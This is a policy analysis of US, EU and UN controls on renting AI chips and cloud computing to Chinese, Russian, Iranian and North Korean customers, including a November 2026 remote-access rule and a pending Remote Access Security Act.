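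National authorities in the EU can make exceptions, for example to permit computing for humanitarian purposes or for the Russian subsidiaries of companies from the EU and partner countries. They can also permit services that are strictly necessary for Russians to contribute to international open-source projects. This exception needs care because a military can download whatever such a project publishes.

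The two computing bans do not name private individuals in Russia, so an engineer who rents a server in his own name for his own project may fall outside them, but a provider that supplied his employer through him would break the ban. The engineer could also have trouble paying, because the same package restricts EU companies from providing Russian nationals and residents with crypto-asset services, electronic money and several kinds of payment service. It also bans transactions in A7A5, a cryptocurrency created with Russian state support.

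The EU has since targeted providers inside Russia too. Its 21st sanctions package, adopted in July 2026, included Beget, a cloud and web hosting company. Conventus Law's *EU sanctions 21st package of restrictive measures against Russia adopted* lists services to companies in Russia's military-industrial complex among the reasons. This is good evidence that Russian defence companies rent computing inside Russia, but web hosting may involve no AI chips.

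### Iran and the licence for communications tools

The US embargo on Iran covers goods, technology and services, and it binds Americans and the foreign companies they own or control. The Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company therefore cannot rent chips to an Iranian customer without US permission, even though it is not a US person under the export rules for China.

The main exception to US sanctions on Iran is for communications. OFAC issued General License D-2 in September 2022 and replaced it in 2024 with a permanent rule, § 560.540. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) explains that the aim is to help ordinary Iranians resist their government's censorship and surveillance. It extends the permission to cloud services that support internet communications or other transactions the regulations allow. Providers can charge for these services, according to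 the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the earlier licence, *OFAC releases new Iran internet guidance* (2023).

It isn't clear exactly which cloud services the Iran rule covers. *OFAC Cuba FAQ 785* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the rule doesn't describe them, but that in May 2024 OFAC listed the services covered by a similar rule on Cuba. The list includes virtual machines and infrastructure-as-a-service, which means renting out computing power. If OFAC reads the Iran rule the same way, an American company could rent virtual machines to an Iranian messaging service.

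A cloud provider still could not rent computing power to the Iranian navy under the licence. Training a model to find ships does not support internet communications, as the licence requires, and the licence excludes paid services that a provider has reason to know are for the Iranian government. A dishonest customer is harder to exclude, because a provider can rarely tell whether a small training job is for a messaging app's spam filter or a warship detector.

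From 17 June 2024, OFAC excluded laptops, tablets and personal computers above a certain performance limit from the devices that people may send to Iran. The general permission for cloud services depends instead on what the service supports, which is harder for a provider to check than a laptop's speed.

### North Korea and the cloud

North Korea faces the broadest restrictions. A 2016 US executive order forbids Americans to export goods, services or technology there without a licence, which rules out ordinary chip rentals. UN sanctions also bind every member state, including China and Malaysia.

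UN Security Council Resolution 2321, adopted in November 2016, prohibits most scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) treats this ban as a reason to examine the country's research partnerships abroad. The ban would clearly matter if a foreign university invited North Korean scientists to train a model on its cluster as part of a joint project. An ordinary commercial rental is less clearly "cooperation", since the provider may supply only a running machine. If the provider knew that the customer was developing weapons, other UN bans on military assistance could apply.

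*Intangible Transfer of Technology (ITT)* (Kim, 2023) describes a related problem that concerned the UN's experts. A foreign researcher can pass controlled knowledge to North Korea by email, in conversation or through training, without shipping anything. Renting chips also involves no shipment, but it provides computing rather than knowledge. Monitoring has become harder because Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel stopped work the following month.

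Hyuk Kim, then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, warned that turning civilian AI to military use is a particular risk in "cloud computing environments that sidestep the need for specialized hardware". DatacenterDynamics quoted him in *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers*. His evidence came from North Korean scientific papers. One described a wargame simulation that used reinforcement learning. In 2022, nuclear scientists published work on genetic algorithms for pressurised water reactors. These algorithms improve solutions by repeatedly combining and altering them.

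These papers show an interest in AI, including for military purposes, but they are weak evidence of a need for rented chips. The researchers could have trained a simple reinforcement-learning agent on a good desktop computer, and a genetic algorithm need not involve a neural network.

Another paper had a Chinese co-author associated with China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company under US financial restrictions. Such a co-author could in principle run an experiment in China and send back the results. No North Korean would then need a cloud account, and the provider would see only a Chinese researcher. The co-authorship is not evidence that this happened.

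Outsiders know little about what computers North Korea has. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) traces the country's AI work back to 1998 and Eunbyul, a program that plays the board game Go, but says secrecy and sanctions make the country's current abilities very hard to assess.

### What Russia can do without foreign clouds

Russia has its own cloud industry. Its market for AI cloud services reached 65.5 billion roubles (roughly $800 million) in 2025, according to *Дорогие GPU и новые риски* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Российская газета. The article also cites a survey in which 12 per cent of organisations were moving their AI work from the cloud to their own machines or planned to give up cloud AI. By late 2026, Russian companies had stopped debating whether to use AI and were focused on keeping their existing systems running, according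 to CNews' *Что происходит на российском рынке ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026).

Russia's harder problem is getting enough chips. It has relied partly on parallel imports, goods brought in without their makers' permission. In November 2026, CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reported that the number of GPU servers arriving this way had fallen sharply from the thousands. In October, Ukrainian drones also hit data centres run by Sber and Yandex, two of Russia's largest technology companies, when the industry was already short of chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

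All this gives Russian companies more reason to rent computing abroad. The Russian military has much less reason to do so, because it can take priority over civilian users at home and its smaller training jobs need very few chips.

Russia can also use models that other countries have trained. *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that Russian businesses are rapidly adopting Chinese models, partly because the models can run on domestic machines. If a Chinese company had trained such a model on rented Nvidia chips, a Russian laboratory could benefit from the rental without making a transaction that sanctions on cloud services could block.

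### Chinese and other providers outside the sanctions

A Chinese provider with its own data centre in China is the most obvious foreign supplier for all three states. US and EU sanctions do not directly bind such a provider if no American or European takes part in the deal. Northwestern Polytechnical University's contracts suggest that small amounts of restricted computing are for sale in China.

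The January 2026 conditions on remote users limit what a Chinese provider could offer on any H200s it received under that policy, but they don't apply to smuggled chips, older chips or chips made by Chinese companies. UN sanctions on North Korea bind China, so a Chinese provider that knowingly served a North Korean weapons laboratory would put its own government in breach.

Western governments can threaten cloud providers that serve Russian customers, and those providers' banks, with sanctions. The EU's 19th sanctions package added 45 organisations to its list of those supporting Russia's military and industry, including some in other countries that help Russia get around export bans. A listed company finds it harder to buy European technology, and a bank that handles its Russian payments risks losing access to the US or EU financial system. A large Chinese cloud company has much more to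 lose from this than a small one that already buys smuggled chips, and a bank might never notice the payment for a small job.

China's own demand for chips also makes a very large rental to Russia less likely. It is less of an obstacle for a military laboratory that wants one server for a week, because the laboratory would not be competing with companies like ByteDance for a whole cluster.

Secrecy would also matter for Russia. It might trust a Chinese provider more than an American one, but its army would still be giving its data to a foreign company.

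### Customers behind foreign companies

A sanctioned customer can also order through a company in an unsanctioned country. OFAC lets an American company sell cloud software for building design to a Russian company's foreign subsidiary if the subsidiary has its own office, staff and business abroad and does not pass the software on. But OFAC forbids the sale as an indirect export if the Russian parent ultimately benefits.

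In one of OFAC's examples of a forbidden deal, employees of a Russian parent company phone the American supplier for help. Those calls would show the supplier that it was serving the parent. People who rent a server may never need to phone, and they can log in through the subsidiary's network, so a cloud provider could follow every rule it knows about and still unknowingly serve the parent.

Russian companies already buy access to foreign AI through intermediaries. CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026) describes a market of "grey" resellers that barely existed at the end of 2025 and grew quickly over the next nine months. These resellers sell access to finished foreign models, not to chips that customers could use to train their own. Still, their success suggests that customers can get around formal bans if they find a willing reseller.

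North Korea has experience with false identities too. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Korean IT workers who used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. Someone who can pass an employer's checks could probably pass a cloud provider's, especially for a small order.

### Has any of them rented AI chips?

No published evidence seems to show that a Russian, Iranian or North Korean military body, defence company or defence-linked university has used rented AI chips, contracted for them or sought them in a public tender. The closest Russian evidence concerns Beget's customers and the grey market for AI models, but neither involves a documented chip rental. For North Korea there is only a researcher's warning.

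The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for China, where analysts can read thousands of military procurement notices. Russia keeps much of its defence procurement secret, and North Korea does not publish such notices. Researchers and journalists have also investigated China much more closely.

| State | US law on AI chips | Law on cloud services | Domestic alternatives | Public evidence of military rentals |
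|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Licence needed; H200-class chips reviewed case by case | Most rentals lawful under US rules until November 2026; large-scale access now restricted | Its own AI chips and many Nvidia chips | Contracts with Chinese suppliers; no documented foreign rental |
| Russia | Licence needed and normally refused | EU bans GPU rentals to Russian organisations; US sanctions cover certain software, consultancy and blocked customers | A domestic cloud industry short of chips and electricity | None for AI chips |
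| Iran | Licence needed even for much weaker chips, and normally refused | US embargo bans services, except mainly those supporting communications | Little public information | None |
| North Korea | Licence needed even for much weaker chips, and normally refused | US bans services; UN bans most scientific and technical cooperation | Very little public information | None |

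## What do the November 2026 rule and the pending bill change?

The remote-access rule requires a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if the data centre gives customers from China, Macau or another D:5 country more than 12 million TPP of computing. About 758 H200s or 334 B200s exceed that limit. Fewer chips can still train almost any specialised military model, and the rule does not cover data centres in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to data centres in the United States and abroad, at any scale, but the Senate has not passed it.

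BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and is open to public comment afterwards. Comments close on 19 January 2027, so the threshold could still change. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the "SI semiconductors" in the rule are AI chips such as the H200.

### What needs a licence

The rule adds a section to the EAR, § 744.24, that controls the supply of chips to data centres. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers AI chips needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to D:5 or Macau customers. The rental itself still does not count as an export. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the position BIS took in its 2009 and 2014 letters without entirely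 overturning it.

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 2,000 H200s to a data centre in Osaka, which has agreed to rent half of them to a company in Shanghai. The seller needs a licence if it knows about the agreement. BIS describes the requirement as applying to chips destined for that data centre, whoever uses them, so the seller would apparently need a licence for all 2,000. One large Chinese customer could therefore hold up chips for the data centre's other customers. That may be part of the reason some sellers stopped all sales to cloud companies that rent to Chinese firms.

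Under the older rules, BIS had to show that somebody knew about a military or weapons purpose. Now it has to show that the seller knew where the customers had their headquarters and roughly how much computing they would get. A data centre can find the amount of computing in its billing records. The headquarters is harder to establish, because the test applies to the ultimate parent company, even when the customer is a subsidiary.

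BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to check their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. In 2009, it had told cloud providers that they did not need to ask about nationality.

On paper, the rule still applies when a D:5 customer goes through a reseller. It covers direct and indirect access, and computing provided "to or for" such a customer. If the Osaka data centre rents its chips to a Singaporean reseller that serves the Shanghai company, the chips count. They should also count if a Singaporean contractor trains a model on the Shanghai company's behalf and hands over the weights, though "for" is vague and BIS may have to explain how far it goes.

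The EAR's *de minimis* rule normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster points out that companies cannot use this exemption when they know about a prohibited use, so American chips inside a server assembled in Malaysia remain controlled.

BIS will review applications case by case, which makes the published policy more lenient towards Chinese companies that rent computing abroad than towards those that own it. Under the January 2026 policy, an application to send an H200 to a data centre that Alibaba owns in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. If a Malaysian company owns the data centre and Alibaba will rent the chip, the application gets a case-by-case review, though BIS could still refuse most such applications.

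### Does the rule cover a military customer?

BIS calls the customer an "entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau when it describes the main licence requirement. But it refers to "companies" in its summary and when it describes the provisions for later changes of use and for existing services. Chinese naval commands and state universities are entities, but people wouldn't normally call them companies.

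The broader reading is much more plausible. BIS says the new control extends an existing one on chips for "entities" headquartered in these places, and it justifies the rule by citing the danger that advanced models will support military and intelligence work. It would make little sense to require a licence when a data centre serves a Shanghai software company but not when it serves the PLA. Still, a data centre operator that already had its chips when it took on a military customer could argue that the word "companies" doesn't cover that customer. BIS could remove the doubt by using "entity" throughout the final version.

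The uncertainty probably affects few real cases. A Chinese military body renting computing power abroad would be more likely to go through a private company, which both words cover, and would probably want fewer than 758 H200s.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

The threshold applies to the chips' combined TPP. The H200 and the fastest version of the H100 each have a TPP of 15,832. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. An A100 performs 312 trillion, for a TPP of 4,992.

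A data centre can therefore give D:5 and Macau customers up to 757 H200s, 333 B200s or 2,403 A100s without passing 12 million TPP. The limit appears to apply to all such customers together. If ten Chinese laboratories each rented 80 H200s in the same building, their total of 12.7 million TPP would put the data centre over the limit, even though each laboratory was far below it.

The control does not cover some weaker chips. The V100, one of the two chips that a PLA unit asked for in July 2024, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5. It is therefore outside the main category of controlled chips described in Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*.

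Here is how some of the rentals and requests described earlier compare with the threshold in size alone. Several of these customers used Chinese suppliers, and the location of their chips is unknown or was in doubt.

| Customer | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern University of Science and Technology | 8 A100s | 40,000 | 0.3% |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, one server | 8 H200s | 127,000 | 1% |
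| Tsinghua University | 80 A100s | 399,000 | 3% |
| USTC's Suzhou institute | 4,000 A100s | 20 million | 166% |
| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwells (counted as B200s) | 83 million | 690% |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 4,500% |

The commercial deals are far above the limit, and most of the university orders are far below it. The exception is the order for 4,000 A100s from USTC, a university that the United States has linked to nuclear programmes. The rule would now cover an order of that size if the chips were in a data centre abroad.

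### What 12 million TPP can train in 90 days

TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length, so dividing by the bit length gives the speed again:

operations per second = aggregate TPP ÷ bit length × 10¹²

At 16 bits, chips totalling 12 million TPP can perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, whether they were H200s, B200s or a mixture. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 757 H200s for those 90 days would cost about $3.3 million.

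That is enough compute to train a substantial general model. It could train a model that activates 49 billion weights per token, as the larger DeepSeek-V4 does, on 8 trillion tokens. It is about 30 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Qwen-2.5 72B, and 11 per cent of its estimate for GPT-4. Training in 8-bit numbers, as some developers do for much of the work, could nearly double the total.

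The threshold limits computing speed but not duration. A company that ran 757 H200s for a year could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Qwen-2.5 72B. Matching GPT-4's training compute would take just over two years, and matching Grok 4's would take more than fifty. A developer competing at the frontier cannot wait that long, since its model would be obsolete before it was finished, but a military that wants a dependable model for its own use might be more patient.

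Nearly all specialised military training falls well below the limit. This includes training detectors for drone and satellite images, training small agents in simulation, and adapting language models to military documents. Even adapting every weight of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model needs only about 182 H200s' worth of memory, or 24 per cent of the limit. Pre-training a large general model quickly is the work that most clearly exceeds it.

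BIS seems to have intended this. It writes that the rule should make it harder for companies in these countries to train advanced models, which could help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule targets the training of general models that might later be adapted for military use. It was not written to catch a laboratory that already has such a model and rents one server to adapt it.

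### Linked data centres

The rule adds up the computing at "linked data centers", so a provider cannot always stay under the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

If a provider puts 500 H200s in each of two connected data centres in Japan and runs them as a single service, a Chinese customer using all of them gets 15.8 million TPP, and the rule applies. If two unrelated companies each rent 500 H200s to the same customer, neither passes the threshold, assuming they have no other customers from D:5 countries. Cases between these two leave much room for argument, because almost every data centre has some digital link to others, and a cloud company may let customers move files between sites without running them as one system.

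The definition works better against large training runs, which need closely connected chips, than against many small jobs. A laboratory could run forty separate fine-tuning attempts at forty unconnected sites.

Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. A company might do this just to make its records easier to check. The firm also says industry should consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

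### Chips that were already abroad

Most of the chips that Chinese companies rent left the factory long before the rule existed. BIS deals with them in two ways.

The first concerns changes of use. If a data centre imported its chips for other customers and later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to D:5 or Macau customers, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence, because a change of use can count as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale, so a data centre cannot avoid the rule by buying chips second-hand.

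The second concerns data centres that were above the threshold before the rule came out. To continue, they must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. BIS says those that do not will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that depends on buying new chips every year or two, but less so for one that bought all its chips in 2025 and plans to rent them out until they wear out.

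BIS threatens the data centre's future supplies but does not plainly say that continuing an existing rental would break the law. Such a rental may involve no new export or change of use, so it is harder to cover under a system built around transfers. BIS might argue that the original deployment was already unlawful, as some of its statements about past rentals suggest, but Morrison Foerster considers those statements contestable.

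The Japanese provider in Tencent's $1.2 billion deal and the Indonesian data centre that INF Tech uses would presumably both need to apply for a licence. BIS could then attach conditions, which it has had no chance to do in such cases. It could ask for a list of users, as it did in the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips, or limit what the customer may do with a trained model. The November rule removed the unenforced control on model weights, so licence conditions would be the most direct way to restrict where the weights go.

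### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, because BIS thinks they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could benefit ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system.

A provider would have trouble checking what a customer runs on rented chips. Recommender systems and language models can use the same chips, and a provider that does not read its customer's files may have only the contract and the customer's word to rely on. If ByteDance rented 5,000 chips for recommendations and then moved 1,000 of them to language models, the provider would need a licence for the new use but might not notice it. Differences in network traffic and memory use could help a provider tell the two apart, but no published test shows that this works when the customer is trying to hide the difference.

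Morrison Foerster also finds it unclear how the exemption fits with the 90-day deadline. A data centre that serves both kinds of work to the same customer has to decide which chips count towards the 12 million before it knows whether it must apply.

### Licences for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company now needs a licence to sell these chips to another company in Malaysia.

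The licence requirement gives BIS some control over small data centres below the 12 million threshold. If a new company in Johor wants 200 H200s, somebody must apply for a licence before the chips arrive, and BIS can ask who will use them. BIS could in principle bar military users from remote access altogether, as it did in the January policy. The requirement does not affect chips already in Johor until somebody moves or sells them.

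Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is there, are exempt from this part if the supplier files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security has published reporting instructions but warns that these may change.

The exemption does not cover the remote-access control. Oracle can receive chips in Malaysia without the new country licence, but its supplier would still need a licence under § 744.24 if it knew the data centre would give ByteDance more than 12 million TPP for work other than recommendations. Japan, where Tencent rents its chips, is not among the five countries, so only the remote-access control applies there.

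The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This would let the government respond fairly quickly if, for example, the business moved from Malaysia to Vietnam.

The rule also covers factories that make chips for foreign designers. These factories must normally presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and BIS has now left fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places that need a licence. This change affects the supply of Chinese-designed chips more than the rental of American ones.

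### Why data centres in the United States fall outside

BIS's remote-access control does not appear to cover chips that an American company buys and installs in the United States. The licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, all of which involve a foreign country. BIS describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located", but it also refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres when it explains the rule's purpose.

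Nanos and colleagues noted on 4 December 2026, two weeks after the rule took effect, that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They could also rent from American providers there.

The table shows the effect on the earlier example of a Chinese customer that rents a thousand H200s to train a model on satellite images. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million. The table assumes that the Malaysian provider imported its chips before the rule, knows who the customer is, has no Americans involved and serves no other D:5 customers.

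| Customer in China | 1,000 H200s in Texas | 1,000 H200s in Malaysia | 700 H200s in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Lawful | Licence needed | Lawful on the 2009 reasoning |
| University on the Entity List | Lawful | Licence needed | Lawful on the 2009 reasoning |
| Military supply unit | Lawful under the EAR; other US rules might apply | Licence needed if the rule covers military bodies | Lawful under the EAR on the 2009 reasoning |
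| Military intelligence unit | Unlawful without a licence | Licence needed if the rule covers military bodies; older limits may also apply | Unclear, as before |

The Texas column has not changed since June because the November 2026 rule left the older military restrictions as they were. Section 744.6 still prohibits an American provider from knowingly helping Chinese military intelligence or weapons designers. The broader rule on military end uses still covers only items, so it does not apply to the supply unit's rental.

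The size of the gap depends on how many chips Chinese customers rent in the United States. If the Center for Technology and Statecraft's figure of 13 per cent is about right, most of their rented computing is outside the country, where the rule applies. But the US share could grow as the rule closes off rentals elsewhere. Renting in the United States exposes an ordinary Chinese company to more US surveillance and a greater risk of suddenly losing access. A military customer would have even more reason to avoid renting there.

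### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its authority, so that the Commerce Department could also control remote access.

The US House version of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person using an item under US export jurisdiction through a network from a different location than the item. The definition covers only use that the Secretary of Commerce determines "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The access must also be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.

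The bill's definition of "remote access" is broad. It covers any "item", so BIS could apply it to software or other equipment as well as AI chips. It sets no minimum amount of computing. The user must be in a different location from the item but need not be abroad, so a foreign researcher in Ohio who logs in to a chip in Virginia would meet that requirement. The main limit is that an activity counts as "remote access" under the bill only if the Secretary finds that it poses a serious risk.

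If the bill passed, no rental would become illegal until BIS wrote regulations saying which users, items and uses need a licence. BIS would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee informed about the risk it wanted to address, how the regulations would address it and the likely effect on the US economy, but the committees could not veto the regulations.

### What the bill would add

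The most obvious addition is authority over chips in the United States. BIS could require an American provider to get a licence before letting a Chinese customer use a cluster in Texas, even though no chip crosses a border.

The bill would also let BIS control the rental itself, in the United States and abroad, whereas under the November rule BIS has to find a shipment or a change of use that it can require a licence for. For example, BIS could require a Malaysian provider to get a licence to keep serving a customer on chips the provider imported years ago, if those chips are subject to US jurisdiction. This would settle much of the argument over the 2009 letter, at least for future rentals.

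The bill sets no minimum volume, which may be its most important feature for military AI. BIS could prohibit military end users and organisations on the Entity List from remotely accessing even a single server. For example, it could bar Northwestern Polytechnical University from a rental that a small Chinese software company could still make. The November rule cannot do this without restricting every small Chinese customer, because it depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing it rents.

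The bill would help only if the provider knew or could find out who the customer was. A front company that passes an identity check for a $590 job now would still pass it if the bill became law. The bill does not itself require know-your-customer checks, though BIS could presumably make them a condition of a licence or an exemption.

The bill's reference to negligence might increase the pressure on providers to check their customers. The older limits on Americans' support for weapons work apply only if the American knows about it, which can make it safer to ask fewer questions. That would protect providers less if BIS could penalise them for carelessness. Read literally, however, the bill requires the foreign user's access to be negligent, and a military laboratory that logs in under a false name is not being negligent. Congress evidently had providers in mind, because the bill's penalties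 apply to people who provide remote access as well as those who use it. The bill also states that the definition does not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability.

### Will it become law?

The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it, and neither version had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it and win another House vote.

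Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, predicted on 12 November, a week before the remote-access rule took effect, that the bill or something like it would move forward. They supported some restrictions but warned that badly designed ones would harm American interests. The rule might make the bill less urgent for some senators, since it deals with the data centres in South-East Asia that attracted most of the attention. It could also strengthen the case for the bill, because it leaves a gap in the United States that only legislation seems likely to close properly. Three weeks later Nanos and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier article, still listed the bill among the legislation they expected.

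### Can BIS enforce the rule abroad?

BIS can refuse a licence from Washington, but it needs staff abroad to find out whether a data centre in Johor has broken the rule. It posts export control officers at a few American embassies and consulates, and one officer may have to cover several countries. These officers normally need the host government's cooperation to inspect a company. Commerce agents who visited Megaspeed in 2025 went with the Singaporean police.

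Inspectors are used to checking that goods are where the buyer said they would be. An officer can count the servers in a data center to confirm that nobody has smuggled them to China, but the count doesn't show who is using them remotely. To find that out, the officer needs customer contracts, ownership records and billing data, and has to trust that the provider has not altered them. Inspecting the racks would not reveal that a provider with 10,000 chips was renting 7,000 of them to Chinese customers instead of the 700 it claimed.

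The new licences should help, because BIS can ask for documents before the chips leave. They will also create a lot of work, since every shipment to five countries with large data-centre industries now needs an application or a report, and each application may involve tracing the owners of several tenants. BIS is short of investigators and could lack the time to check the forms against what the data centres are doing.

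BIS also has to enforce a rule that, according to its own press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow whom Stan quotes had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. BIS has since published answers to common questions, but companies will want to know whether its officials interpret the rule the same way as the people who drafted it.

Suppliers may do some of the enforcement. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. These companies have much more to lose than a small data centre. They can stop a delivery without proving that anyone has broken the law, but they have less influence over chips they have already delivered.

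How strictly the government will enforce the controls is partly a political choice. Rhodium Group describes two directions for US policy, a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls on chips and computing, and thinks a middle path is more likely than either. Commerce's handling of Megaspeed fits that expectation, since the department reportedly delayed listing the company for months and then listed it within days of issuing the remote-access rule.

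BIS has also warned governments that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and people involved in evasion could go on the Entity List or face a temporary ban on receiving exports.

These threats could matter more to Malaysia or Singapore than a fine on a single data centre, since both want to keep their place in the chip trade. They give a government a reason to let American inspectors in and to demand better records from its own cloud companies. But Commerce would have to decide how much evasion a government can miss before that counts as tolerating it, and governments are least likely to notice small rentals. A Malaysian regulator could shut down every unlicensed cluster above 12 million TPP and still not know that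 a Chinese military laboratory was using eight chips under another name.

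## Would closing the gap slow military AI, and at what cost?

Closing the gap would probably delay the large general models that Chinese companies build and the PLA later adapts, perhaps by several months. It would hardly affect specialised military models, which need so few chips that a laboratory could use smuggled, older or Chinese-made ones. So far the costs have fallen mainly on data centres and investors in South-East Asia, but China has threatened countermeasures.

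### Is it inconsistent to control chips but not rentals?

The basic argument for closing the gap, as Tan sets it out, is that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip but let the same customer use it over the internet. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act in the House, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. When BIS released the text of its remote-access rule on 16 November, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

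But a government could also be consistent by allowing both sales and rentals. The United States moved partway there in January 2026, when it made H200s easier to license for China. Renting also gives the United States more control than selling, because a provider can cut off a customer's access but can't take back a chip that is already in China. That advantage is smaller for training, since a customer who loses access still keeps the trained model's weights.

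The November rule is also inconsistent, because it leaves out data centres in the United States. Tan had warned six months earlier that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones.

### Would slowing Chinese companies slow the PLA?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that closing the gap would slow military AI, because the PLA adapts models from China's leading AI companies. The effect on those companies depends on how much of their computing they rent. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that computing rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027 (cited in Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). ChinaTalk's figures imply a share of about 36 per cent.

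If the computing available to Chinese companies doubles every year, losing 23 per cent of it would set them back by about four and a half months, and losing 36 per cent by nearly eight. The real delay could be shorter, because companies can rent computing in the United States, apply for licences or buy more Chinese chips. It could be longer for the largest models, which need thousands of fast chips in one place, because that is hard to find in China.

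Delaying Alibaba wouldn't necessarily delay the PLA, which can keep using the models it has already downloaded. Nobody seems to have measured how much a better general model improves a military system built on it, so the claim that slowing Alibaba would slow military AI is plausible but untested.

People also disagree about how much a delay of a few months matters. Rhodium Group traces the disagreement to differing views of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. The AI company Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think that models may soon build their successors without human help, and that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, treats recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. Even a short delay could be very valuable if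 Anthropic is right, whereas if Huang is right, it would mean that the PLA gets similar models a little later.

### Could a military use other chips?

Nvidia argues that China's military doesn't need Nvidia's products because it has plenty of domestic chips. Smuggled chips are another substitute for rented computing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025. If one in a thousand reached military laboratories, those laboratories would have the equivalent of more than 80 servers with eight H100s each.

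Customs records provide some evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, but this difference is very large.

Supporters of export controls reply that Chinese factories cannot make up for the loss of American chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It estimates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would produce only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in the first year and 2 per cent in the second. Epoch AI likewise expects less than 4 per cent in 2026.

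SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about one part of the supply. It estimates that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's processors, could make tens of millions of dies a year for them if it used all its advanced capacity. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, but a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to feed it data quickly. Epoch AI identifies this memory as the main bottleneck. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent.

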